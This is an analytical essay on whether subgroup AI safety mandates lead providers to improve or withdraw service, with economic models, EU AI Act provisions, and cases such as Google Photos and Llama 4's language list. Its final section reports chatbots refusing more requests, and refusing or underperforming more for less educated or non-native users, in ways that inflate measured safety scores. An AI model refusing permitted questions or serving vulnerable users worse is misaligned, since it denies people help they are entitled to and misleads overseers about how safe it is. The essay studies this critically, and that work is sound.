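# Will subgroup-specific AI safety mandates lead providers to withdraw service?

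## What a subgroup-specific AI safety mandate requires

A subgroup-specific AI safety mandate legally requires an AI service to meet a standard of safety or accuracy for a named part of the population, or requires reporting on how well the service works for those people. Whether such mandates lead companies to improve a service or to stop offering it is an open question. A company required to make its chatbot safe for minors, for example, could bar them from using it instead.

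Under many wordings of the law, a provider can comply with a subgroup-specific mandate either by meeting the safety standard for that subgroup or by withdrawing the service. The provider is the company that puts the AI service on the market. A *subgroup* is a population defined by a trait such as age, language, skin tone or disability, whose results are measured separately. *Withdrawal* means ending, blocking or narrowing a service for a subgroup, language, place or use.

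### Why one system serves some people worse than others

AI systems learn from examples, and some people supply far more of them than others. The effect is easy to measure in speech recognition, which turns speech into text, because anyone with a correct transcript can count the errors. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used recognisers on recordings of real speakers. The systems got between 18.2% and 29.4% of words wrong for English-speaking children, compared with between 0.2% and 2.9% for English speakers aged 50 and over. The comparison is rough because the two groups came from different collections of recordings and some samples held only 300 clips. But the researchers had excluded noisy recordings of children, so bad sound probably explains only part of the gap.

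Tay and colleagues point out that developers train and test these systems mostly on recordings of working-age adults with fairly standard speech. Their Chinese results fit that explanation. On Chinese child speech, six of the seven systems got between 39.9% and 65.1% of characters wrong, while Qwen2-Audio, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 23.4% wrong. The researchers attribute its lower error rate to its probably broader Chinese training data. A later benchmark, *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), used ten hours of speech per age group in each of the two languages and also found a gap for children and for older adults.

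Limited testing then keeps developers from seeing the problem. Tay and colleagues tested Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser, on recordings of real children and on computer-generated child voices reading the same transcripts. It got 21.7% of words wrong on the real children but only 3.7% on the synthetic voices. A developer who relied on synthetic voices would have concluded that the product already worked for children. The team could not build child and older-adult tests for Japanese or Korean because good recordings are too scarce. A regulator trying to enforce a standard for those speakers would face the same shortage.

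A system can also treat everyone identically and still be less safe for some people, because their needs differ. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading chatbots for health and financial advice, using questions that contained no personal details. An AI judge then scored the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first without and then with a profile of an imaginary user. Professionals had written the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability, and the highly vulnerable users faced several compounding problems, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. For these users, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge saw the profile. For users with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose.

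Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge's scores against a large set of human ratings, so the size of the drop deserves little weight, but the scores fell for all three chatbots and in both subjects. Including as many as five facts about the user in the question did not fully close the gap, which suggests that a provider cannot simply rely on vulnerable people to describe their circumstances.

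### Five kinds of mandate

Suppose a speech tool gets 5% of adults' words wrong and 25% of children's, with an error rate of 10% for half the children and 40% for the other half. (The figures are invented, but the 5% and 25% are not far from measured rates.) A legislature that wants to help the children has several policy options, which leave the tool's maker different amounts of freedom.

- A duty to report results by group obliges the maker to disclose both figures, 5% and 25%. It may leave the tool exactly as it is and go on selling it to schools. Its costs are the measurement and whatever embarrassment follows.
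- A *floor* is a minimum level of performance or safety that the service must reach for a named group, for instance an error rate of at most 10% for children. The maker chooses its own method of getting there, and the adults' results do not matter. Unless some other rule obliges it to serve children, it may also stop serving them.
- A limit on the gap between groups might allow a difference of at most five percentage points. The maker can bring the children's error rate down to 10%. It can also let the adults' rate rise to 20%, or drop the children, after which there is no second group to compare.
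- A duty to assess and be audited obliges the maker to study how the tool fails children and to let an outsider check the work. What the maker does about the findings remains its own affair, unless the law adds a duty to fix them.
- A ban on certain features for the group might forbid a chatbot to engage minors in romantic role-play. The provider may offer minors everything else. But it now has to know who is a minor, and if it cannot tell, it may find it cheaper to remove the feature for everybody or to remove the minors.

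A provider can thus comply directly with a floor or a gap limit by withdrawing service. Withdrawal gains it much less under a pure reporting or audit duty, where a bad result breaks no rule. Given the advice experiment, a gap limit has another weakness. A chatbot that gives every user the same answer shows no gap in its output, even though acting on that answer is more dangerous for some users than for others.

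The maker of the speech tool could also meet the 10% floor without changing the software, by serving only the half of the children whom the tool already understands. This is *selection*, improving measured results by choosing whom to serve. *Coverage*, the share of a subgroup or of its requests that a provider serves, would fall from 100% to 50%, but an inspector who looked only at error rates would record a success. *Risk adjustment* means correcting a provider's results for how hard its users are to serve, so that a company with many hard-to-understand children does not look worse than a company with few. *Levelling down* means reaching equality by making the service worse for some people and better for nobody, as the maker would do if it let the adults' error rate rise to 20%.

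### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act addresses subgroups mainly through reporting requirements and rules about data. These provisions apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and AI systems in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The current wording of Article 13(3)(b), on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends it to be used. The provider gives this information to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a school. Article 13 does not require the provider to publish it.

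According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups for whom the provider intends the system. The provider must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, take measures against those biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. Neither article sets a minimum score for any group.

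The scope of these duties depends largely on a system's intended purpose. The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that writes "for adults only" into its instructions therefore has a good argument that it need not report children's results or collect children's voices. Children may keep using the product even though the company has formally withdrawn it from them. Article 13 limits this option somewhat, because the instructions must also disclose foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and children's use of an adult product will often be foreseeable.

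*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) found that most of the Act's rules against discrimination apply only to high-risk systems, and that the rules govern the data going into a system more than its results. Amendments in 2026 did not change that balance in Articles 10 and 13, but they did remove one obstacle to measurement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) inserted Article 4a, which lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission also covers systems that are not high-risk, but it creates no duty to look for bias in them.

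The same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. As of December 2026, Articles 10 and 13 do not yet apply. They will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that drops a group from its European product in 2026 may be anticipating these articles, but it cannot be avoiding a current duty under them.

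### The case for disclosure instead of thresholds

A general-purpose chatbot mostly falls outside the high-risk rules, and some scholars think it should stay outside any rule that sets required results for groups. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, start from the premise that a system's fairness depends on its use. A hiring tool has a known use, so a legislature can limit the gap in selection rates between groups. For instance, if each group's rate must be at least 80% of the other's, a tool that passes 50% of the men must pass at least 40% of the women. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of its uses in advance, and a uniform correction can spoil a good use. A model "de-biased" so that it never produces racist language may be useless for finding the clauses in old property deeds that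 barred people of certain races from a house.

Researchers also do not yet understand well how a developer's training choices affect the products that other companies build on the model. Raman and colleagues therefore ask for transparency from providers "rather than imposing context-agnostic requirements". Providers would study how their decisions affect different groups and disclose which companies they supply. Deployers, who are closer to users, would disclose which social groups use the product, how it personalises its answers and what people use it for. They would share the sensitive parts only with auditors and agencies, and would test the product before and after release.

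The argument is strongest for a company that supplies a model but has no direct contact with users. Raman and colleagues limit their question about providers to those "who are *not* also deployers". The chatbot company in the opening example is both a provider and a deployer. It runs the product, can often find out or estimate a user's age, and knows a good deal about what teenagers ask. Ignorance of the setting is therefore a poor reason to exempt it from a floor for minors, though it may be a good reason to exempt the supplier of the underlying model.

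One advantage of a disclosure duty is that it sets no threshold for a provider to escape by withdrawing service. Figures on who uses a product would also show when a group disappears from it. Raman and colleagues concede that disclosure guarantees nothing where the people affected have no means of redress, and that collecting group labels can expose non-citizens or queer users to surveillance. They also hope that public fairness or safety scores will push companies to compete, but such scores give a company a reason to be selective about its users even when no law sets a minimum score.

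Providers can also avoid a mandate without withdrawing service. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but exempts tools that work under human oversight. Raman and colleagues note that empirical studies find such oversight often fails to prevent bias. An employer may therefore avoid the audit requirement by adding a human reviewer, without improving the tool or turning anyone away.

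### Withdrawal by order and withdrawal by choice

Sometimes a service disappears because the law said it must. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For an app whose very purpose is to undress people in photographs, the prohibition is an order to leave the market. The maker of a general image generator is in a different position: under the European Union regulation it may stay if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against such output, so if it leaves, it has chosen to. (Shutting minors out as customers would not help it, since the law protects the people in the pictures, whether or not they use the product.)

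Withdrawal is evidence that mandates drive providers away only when the provider chooses it. If a legislature bans companion chatbots for everyone under 16, companies that close those accounts are doing what the legislature intended. If it instead sets a minimum safety standard for users under 16, companies that close the same accounts are choosing to withdraw, which the legislature may not have wanted.

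A safety mandate can be hard to distinguish from a ban, because a condition that no company can meet amounts to a ban. California's AB 1064, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have allowed companion chatbots for children only if they met safety conditions. Such a law is a mandate rather than a ban if a provider could lawfully keep serving the group by improving the service, with methods and at a cost within its reach. If a competitor keeps serving the group under the same law, that is good evidence that the provider could have done so too. If every provider leaves at once, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the standard was impossible to meet or only expensive.

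## How a provider chooses between improving and withdrawing

A provider that must meet a floor for one group has three options. It can improve the service, keep offering it as it is and risk a penalty, or withdraw it from the group. A simple model with one provider and one group compares the provider's profit over a year under each option:

- Improve: n(m − c) − K + S − p1·L
- Stay without improving: n·m − p0·L
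- Withdraw: −X

Here n is the number of users in the group, and m is the margin, the yearly profit on each user before the provider spends anything on the mandate. Improvement has a cost per user, c, such as running a second program to check each answer for safety, and a fixed cost, K. The fixed cost covers work such as collecting recordings, hiring speakers of a language to write tests, and repeating those tests after each software update, which costs about the same for a thousand users as for a million. K is a yearly figure, so the provider spreads one-off expenses over the years they are useful.

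S is the *spillover*, the gain for other users from improving the service for one group. A speech recogniser trained on more children's voices might also make fewer mistakes with some adults. The formula includes only the part of this gain that the provider receives as money.

L is what the provider loses if a regulator or court finds the service below the floor, including fines, damages and lost business. The chance of that finding within a year is p0 without improvement and p1 with it. A provider still runs some risk after improving, because the service may fall short of the floor or a test on a few hundred recordings may give a misleading result.

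X is the *exit cost*, what the provider loses by withdrawing. It includes lost revenue from linked products, damage to reputation and any legal penalty for leaving. X excludes the group's own margin, n·m, because the line above already counts it.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company offers a chatbot in a language with 200,000 users. The margin (m) is $4 per user and the added cost (c) is $0.50 per user. The fixed cost (K) is $1.5 million, the spillover (S) is $0.2 million and the loss (L) is $5 million. The chance of a finding is 0.6 without improvement (p0) and 0.1 with it (p1). Withdrawing costs $0.3 million (X).

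If the company improves the chatbot, it earns $0.7 million from the users and $0.2 million from spillover, but it pays $1.5 million in fixed costs and faces an expected penalty of $0.5 million, so it loses $1.1 million. The table compares this result with the other two options, a language ten times as large, and a case in which K falls to $0.4 million and p1 to 0.02.

| Option | 200,000 users | 2 million users | 200,000 users, lower K and p1 |
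|---|---|---|---|
| Improve | −$1.1m | $5.2m | $0.4m |
| Stay without improving | −$2.2m | $5.0m | −$2.2m |
| Withdraw | −$0.3m | −$0.3m | −$0.3m |

The company withdraws its service in the small language and improves it in the large one, although the law and the technology are the same for both. The fixed cost is $7.50 per user in the small language, nearly twice the margin, and $0.75 per user in the large one. Improving becomes better than withdrawing at about 429,000 users.

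In the last column the company stays and improves, mainly because K is lower. Cutting K alone would bring the result of improving to zero, which is better than withdrawing. If only p1 were cut, improving would still lose $0.7 million and the company would withdraw.

### What a larger penalty does

For the large language, a penalty below $4.6 million doesn't change what the company does, because improving the chatbot would cost more than the expected penalties it would avoid. Between $4.6 million and $60 million, the company improves the chatbot. Above $60 million, it withdraws the service, because even the improved chatbot has a 10% chance of failing and that risk outweighs the benefit of staying.

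No penalty will make the company improve its service in the small language. It ignores the floor while L is below about $1.8 million and leaves once L is higher. Even if the penalty were zero, improving would lose it $0.6 million, while leaving loses it $0.3 million. Legislatures that want the small language served therefore have to change another term, for instance by paying for shared test recordings, which lowers K, or by penalising withdrawal, which raises X. If K falls below $0.7 million, the company improves and at worst loses less than it would by leaving. If X rises above $1.1 million, it also improves, but it keeps losing $1.1 million a year on the language and so has a reason to look for a way out.

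A fixed penalty also becomes too small for very large groups. Above 2.4 million users, the company in the example would do best to leave the chatbot as it is, because improvement costs another $0.50 per user while L stays at $5 million. A penalty that grows with the number of people affected would solve that problem. At $2.50 per user, it would still be $5 million for the large language but only $0.5 million for the small one, so the small language's chatbot would stay available but unimproved.

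Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, also find a threshold below which a penalty has no effect. In their model an institution chooses among people, such as loan applicants, and pays a penalty that grows with the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. Suppose it would lose $50 on the least unprofitable applicant it now rejects from the worse-off group. Raising that group's acceptance rate by one percentage point would then cost 5 cents per applicant in the whole pool if the group makes up a tenth of the pool, and 25 cents if it makes up half. A weaker penalty is enough for the smaller group, which is the reverse of the language example. The difference comes from K: their institution pays no fixed cost to serve a group. For AI services, then, the disadvantage of small groups depends on how much of the cost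 of improvement is really fixed. (The institution can also narrow the gap by rejecting profitable applicants from the better-off group, which is levelling down.)

The same reasoning can apply to individuals within a group. A surgeon whose patient death rates are public may avoid severe cases, because the fee for each one comes with a higher chance of a bad rating.

### Knowing whom to exclude

The company in the example can withdraw easily because it can readily tell who belongs to the group, since software can recognise the language of a message. Age is harder to determine. A provider that wants to exclude minors needs *age assurance*, methods of estimating or checking a user's age, and these are sometimes wrong.

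Suppose the group is teenagers, the invented figures stay the same, and the service also has 10 million adult users worth $4 each. If the age check wrongly locks out 3% of the adults, withdrawal costs another $1.2 million, for a total of $1.5 million. Improving the service loses $1.1 million, so it is the better choice. This assumes that the provider can give everyone the improved version at no further cost. If teenagers need a separate version, the provider has to check ages for that too, but adults mistaken for teenagers get a restricted service instead of none.

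A company whose camera software works badly on darker skin would have to classify its customers by skin tone to turn some of them away, which would probably bring lawsuits and outrage. The company is more likely to improve the software or drop the feature for everyone. So among groups of similar size, selective withdrawal will probably occur mostly where membership is easy to detect and excluding people is socially tolerable.

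### What the theory of minimum standards adds

The model above has only one provider, so no one else serves the users it drops. Economists who study floors, which they call minimum quality standards, usually model a whole market.

Leland's *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), an early and influential example, concerns markets such as medicine, in which sellers know how good they are but buyers do not. The blog Healthcare Economist explains that because buyers cannot tell good doctors from bad ones, all doctors charge the same price, which reflects average quality. Better doctors have better-paid alternatives, so the best of them stay out of the market, and average quality falls.

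Suppose doctors' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the going price attracts all those up to 0.6, so the average quality on offer is 0.3. A licence that requires at least 0.2 removes a third of these doctors and raises the average to 0.4 before anyone else reacts. Patients will then pay more, and the higher price draws in doctors from above 0.6. But the standard also removes supply, so it can be set too high. It helps most where buyers care a great deal about quality, demand reacts little to price, and extra quality costs little to provide. Leland adds that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

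Sources disagree about how generally licensing raises welfare. According to Healthcare Economist, Leland shows that some licensing always does so if buyers know nothing about quality, but in the paper's abstract Leland claims a benefit only "in a number of cases". Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, rejects the stronger conclusion for markets in which suppliers' opportunity costs fall rather than rise.

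In Leland's model, the standard works by driving out weak sellers. That is reasonable if other sellers can take on their customers. But *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2017) points out that all buyers in the model are alike. The model therefore has no group that is harder or more expensive to serve than the rest, as speakers of a small language are. If high fixed costs drove out their first provider, a second one would have to pay them too.

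Berk and van Binsbergen show that a standard's effect on buyers can depend on whether skilled sellers replace those it removes. In their model, unskilled "charlatans" also sell the service, and the number of skilled professionals is fixed, so a higher price cannot bring in more of them as it can in Leland's model. Buyers already pay less because they might get a charlatan. When a standard removes some charlatans, the price rises to match the better odds, which by itself leaves buyers no better or worse off. But with fewer sellers, competition weakens and the price rises further, so buyers end up worse off.

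They find that disclosure harms buyers in the same way, by driving charlatans out, although it raises the combined welfare of buyers and sellers. This qualifies the argument that a reporting duty gives providers no reason to withdraw, because a provider whose published results for a group are very poor may lose so many customers that it withdraws even without a minimum standard. For AI services, it matters whether another company could enter within a reasonable time, which seems likely for English-speaking teenagers and less likely for speakers of a language with few recordings.

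### Can a floor bring more people into the market?

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) has the most hopeful result. As with K, higher quality means higher fixed costs, and buyers differ in how much they will pay for quality. Without a standard, one firm sells a good product and the other a poor one, because similar products would lead to a price war. A minimum standard forces the second firm to improve its product. The first firm also raises its quality to keep the products different, but by less, since each further improvement costs more than the last. The products are now more alike, so prices fall relative to quality, and all consumers gain, including some who previously bought nothing and now start buying.

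This result depends on the floor being mild enough for both firms to stay. *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (Lutz, 2005) shows that a stricter floor can drive out the firm with the better product. In its model of a similar market, one firm's costs are 50% higher than the other's. At first the high-cost firm sells the better product, with a quality of 0.085 in the model's units, while the low-cost firm sells a product of quality 0.021. The government then sets a floor of 0.043. The low-cost firm can no longer make a profit at the cheap end, so it moves up to a quality of 0.125. The high-cost firm cannot compete with it there and leaves, even though its original product had about twice the required quality.

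The quality on sale is now nearly 50% higher than that of the best product before the floor. But Lutz's formulas imply that the share of people who buy anything falls from 80% to 50%, because the remaining firm charges a monopoly price.

How strict a floor the weaker firm can meet without losing money depends on the market. In a related model, Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, calculate that the weaker firm's profit reaches zero when the floor is about twice the quality it would have chosen freely. They do not analyze stricter floors. Their firms compete by deciding how much to sell, as firms do when they must build capacity in advance. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that even a mild floor lowers total welfare in such a market. Napel and Oldehaver explain that both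 firms earn less and that some people who are willing to pay little for quality stop buying. A floor can therefore leave some people without a service even if no provider withdraws.

Models of trade between countries are the closest match to a minimum standard for one group. Boom (1995), in *Asymmetric International Minimum Quality Standards and Vertical Differentiation*, considers two firms that sell in two countries with different standards and cannot tailor their products to each country. If both firms stay, the stricter standard raises quality in both countries. According to Petropoulou (2008), in *International Trade, Minimum Quality Standards and the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Boom also finds that a firm may leave the stricter country if the standards differ enough. In Petropoulou's own model, firms can choose a separate quality for each market. AI companies fall somewhere between these cases,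 because they often run one model for everybody but can add filters or restrictions for a particular country or age group. Tailoring makes it cheaper to comply for one group but also reduces the benefit to everybody else.

### When a weak floor makes AI less safe

An AI product often passes through two companies, one that builds a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a particular use, such as tutoring children. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask which of the two a floor should bind. They call the first company the generalist and the second the specialist. The generalist moves first and brings the product to safety level β0. The specialist then raises it to β1. Safer products earn more, and the two companies agree beforehand how to divide the revenue. In the simplest version their profits are:

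- Generalist: δrβ1 − c0β0²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

Here δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c0 and c1 set each company's cost of safety work. Because costs grow with the square of the effort, dividing the work costs less than leaving it to one company.

Let r, c0 and c1 all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, which reaches 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires only the specialist to ensure a safety level of 0.49. The generalist can stop spending on safety because it knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway and can still make a small profit. The product's safety level then falls slightly to 0.49, while the generalist's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls to about 0.005.

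With these values, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter, and a floor below 0.375 changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that when safety is the only attribute, costs have this form and the two companies share the revenue, at least one floor on the specialist lowers safety. Their simulations show that a floor can also lower safety when the companies invest in both safety and performance.

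In the proof, a floor on the specialist can backfire only if it is below the level of safety the market would reach without it. This limits how far the proof applies to subgroup mandates, because legislatures mostly write them when a group is badly served, and such floors demand more than the market provides. If a speech tool gets 25% of children's words wrong, a 10% limit on errors cannot backfire in this way, but a floor that the specialist's product already exceeds could.

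Regulating both companies works better in the model. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Both gain because each wanted the other to invest more but could not rely on a promise to do so. This supports placing some of the duty under a subgroup mandate on the supplier of the underlying AI model, while the argument that suppliers cannot foresee how others will use their models supports exempting them. The two positions are compatible if the supplier's duty covers things it can control, such as the range of languages and ages in its tests.

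Laufer and colleagues use a simple model of withdrawal: if either company abstains, the product does not appear and both earn zero. In the equal-split example, this happens once a floor on the specialist alone exceeds 2, four times the unregulated level. The model leaves out exit costs and the losses of users who relied on the product. The paper's definition of backfiring covers only products that stay on sale, so it is weak evidence that mandates drive providers away. The paper does suggest that the specialist would leave first, because a company with a profit of 0.005 could not absorb an unexpected cost.

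### Where the one-year model is too simple

Companies sometimes keep serving groups on which they lose money. A provider may like to advertise how many languages it supports, or may have promised a government to support a particular one. Either motive fits easily into the model as a larger X, but an observer can then explain any decision afterwards by assuming the provider valued prestige enough. A public promise made before the mandate is better evidence, because others can see it and estimate how much breaking it would harm the provider.

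Providers also compete for future users. Suppose the number of users of the small language in the example grows 50% a year. Improving is worse than leaving in the first two years and slightly better in the third. Over five years, it earns about $1.7 million more than leaving, before discounting for the delay. A company with plenty of cash might accept the early losses, especially if users tend to stay with the first assistant they learn to use, but a small company might not survive them. Providers could also keep serving teenagers for this reason, since they will be adult customers within a few years.

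General-purpose models present a more serious problem for the formula, because one improvement can serve many groups. If the $1.5 million could be split across ten languages of 200,000 speakers each, the cost would be $0.15 million per language, and improving would earn $0.25 million per language. The provider would then decide about all ten together, so calculating the profit for each language separately would give the wrong answer. How much of the cost can be shared depends on the kind of work. A better method for recognising a user in distress may carry over to many languages, but somebody still has to test it in each one.

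A provider's withdrawal matters less if another provider takes its users, but small exclusions by several providers can add up. Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, prove that if the share of people each firm serves differs between two groups by at most some amount, the share with no provider differs by at most that amount times the number of firms. Five firms with gaps of four percentage points, all in the same direction, would leave a gap of 20 points. Thibodeau and colleagues also note that the groups are perfectly equal by this measure when nobody buys anything, so they recommend that regulators count economic activity as well.

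Finally, the provider's profit doesn't include most of what users gain. In the first example, withdrawing saves the provider $0.8 million compared with improving. If each of the 200,000 users valued the improved chatbot at $20 a year more than they pay for it, they would together lose $4 million. Withdrawing can therefore be the right business decision even when users lose far more than the provider saves.

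### Do falling AI costs lower K?

Cheaper and more capable AI should reduce the engineering part of K. Coding agents can adapt software and write tests, and a new general model may work better in a small language without extra work by the provider. The cost of finding out whether the service is safe for real people will probably fall more slowly, because cheap tests can mislead. In Tay and colleagues' comparison of real and synthetic child voices, the synthetic voices made a poor recogniser look good. Suppose half of the $1.5 million in the example pays for recordings of real speakers and human judges. Even if all the engineering became free, K would be $0.75 million, just above the $0.7 million at which the company would stay.

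Cheaper computing also lowers c, and cheaper tests lower p1 by letting a provider find its failures before a regulator does. But better AI makes it easier to estimate a user's age or recognise a risky topic, so a provider that shuts a group out loses fewer other customers.

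## Forms of withdrawal, from closed accounts to more refusals

The one-year model treats withdrawal as a single decision that ends the service for a whole group. In practice, a provider can withdraw only partly, and the milder forms are harder to see. The table lists six forms, starting with the most visible.

| Form | What users notice | What a regulator can detect | Measured performance for the group |
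|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the product | A closure notice | The closure itself | No results remain |
| Blocking a group or place | A locked account or an error page | The block, by trying to sign up | Few or no results remain |
| Removing a feature | A missing button or an empty search | The gap, if someone tests that feature | Rises, because the failing task is gone |
| Narrowing the intended use | Usually nothing | The new wording in the documents | Rises, if tests follow the documents |
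| Refusing more requests | Some unanswered questions | A higher refusal rate, if it compares groups | Often rises, if refusals don't count |
| Letting quality or support decline | Slower or worse help | The decline, if it has earlier results | Falls |

In three of these forms, the group's score can go up although the provider has repaired nothing.

### Closing a service: the Berkeley lectures

A provider can hardly hide that it has ended a product or blocked a group, as some chatbot companies did with minors. But people can often get around a block that relies on location or a stated age, and those who do are missing from the service's figures for the group.

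Outside AI, the University of California, Berkeley, withdrew its free online lecture recordings from nearly everyone. After a complaint by the National Association of the Deaf, the US Department of Justice found in August 2016 that much of this material was inaccessible to people with disabilities, for instance because videos lacked accurate captions, and that Berkeley was therefore violating the Americans with Disabilities Act. The university warned that the changes the department wanted would be extremely expensive. In March 2017 it began moving more than 20,000 video and audio recordings behind a login for its own students and staff, citing the finding as one of several reasons, along with protecting the lecturers' intellectual property.

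This was levelling down, because hearing people outside the university lost the lectures without deaf people gaining any. The one-year model would have predicted it. Berkeley earned nothing per viewer to offset the cost of captions, and closing the archive did it little harm beyond some bad publicity.

In 2022, six years after the finding, Berkeley and the department agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. It required the university to ensure that its future online content and the vast majority of its existing content were accessible. The legal duty applied to whatever Berkeley offered the public online, so closing one archive could not end the dispute. To avoid the duty by withdrawing content, the university would have had to stop publishing online altogether.

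### Removing a feature: Google Photos

A provider can also keep the product and remove the part that fails. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos, which labels pictures by what they show, had labelled photos of Black people as gorillas. Google responded by blocking the label, as *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (The New York Times, 2023) recounts.

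Eight years later the newspaper tested the app on 44 pictures. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), the app found cats and kangaroos but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, even though some of the pictures showed primates. Apple's photo app could not find gorillas either. The AI Incident Database's *Apparent Failure to Accurately Label Primates in Image Recognition Software* adds that Microsoft's OneDrive failed to identify any animals and that Amazon Photos used labels that were too broad. Apple's result suggests that a company may avoid a label after seeing a competitor's scandal, though Microsoft's may only mean that its software was weak.

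Google removed the "gorilla" label from its photo app for everybody, as companies tend to do when they cannot sort their customers by skin tone. This gave the app a perfect score on a test that counts how often it calls a Black person a gorilla, but such a test cannot show whether the underlying software has learned to tell the two apart. The removal did Google little harm because few people need that label to search their photos. Removing a popular feature, such as grouping pictures by face, would have done more harm and given Google a stronger reason to repair it.

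The newspaper's test is more than three years old, and Google has since added a search tool based on its Gemini models, so a search for gorillas may now give different results. Google still blocks some searches. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Google Photos blocked words such as "cannabis" and "marijuana", even where the drug is legal. The block also covered the older search function.

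### Narrowing the intended use: supported languages

Some providers withdraw support in a model's documentation but leave the model available. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is an open-weight model, so anyone who accepts its licence can download and run it. Its model card, the document that describes its training and limits, lists 12 supported languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese. It describes use in any other language as out of scope, although the training text covered 200 languages. Other developers may adapt the model to more languages, but they are then responsible for its safety.

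A Swahili speaker who uses the model will not notice any of this, because the model will still answer in Swahili. Meta still provides the service but has withdrawn responsibility for the language. This can be worse for the user than a block, because a blocked user would know to look elsewhere.

Declaring languages unsupported can greatly raise a model's measured safety. In a hypothetical example, a model gives safe answers 95% of the time in 12 languages and 75% of the time in eight others. If the tests weight all 20 equally, its average is 87%. If the developer declares the eight weaker languages unsupported and the tests cover only supported languages, the average rises to 95% without any change to the model.

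A short list of supported languages may also accurately reflect what the developer has tested. A developer that has tested only 12 languages should tell its customers so, and a regulator that punished short lists would encourage developers to claim support they had never checked. If a language disappears from the list shortly after a mandate takes effect or a bad test result comes out, the developer has probably withdrawn service. A language that was never on the list is much weaker evidence of withdrawal.

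### Refusing more requests

Refusal is a partial withdrawal because the group keeps its accounts but gets fewer answers. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions from a group and answers 80 safely and 20 unsafely. The provider adds a filter that refuses 25 of these questions, of which 15 would have had unsafe answers and 10 safe ones. The chatbot now gives 70 safe answers and five unsafe ones, so the safe share of its answers rises from 80% to 93%, but it answers only 75% of the questions. The provider would now meet a 90% minimum for safe answers, unless the regulator counted refusals as failures. Fifteen people avoid an unsafe answer and 10 lose a safe one, so whether the filter is an improvement depends on how harmful the unsafe answers would have been.

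The filter in this example is good at picking out unsafe answers. Research on *selective classification* shows that filters can do this poorly for the groups a mandate is meant to protect. A selective classifier sorts items into categories but abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested such systems on five collections of photos, chest X-rays and texts. As the systems abstained more, average accuracy rose in all five, but the least accurate group often gained little.

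In one of the text tasks, the system had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When it answered only half the cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. In a task on hair colour in photos, accuracy for the worst-served group fell.

This happens because a system can be confidently wrong. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a system trained on X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed yet. A confidence threshold keeps these wrong answers because their confidence is high, and it can discard correct answers whose confidence is low. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining improved accuracy for every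 group if developers had first trained the system to be about equally accurate for all of them. That training requires group labels, which developers don't always have.

These results carry over only loosely to chatbots, whose refusals depend less on a single confidence score than on what their training rewarded. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) studied language models directly in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions to GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3-8B. They placed a short biography of the supposed user before each question, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. As a control, they also asked the questions without a biography.

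| Model | Refusals, no biography | Refusals, less educated non-native speaker |
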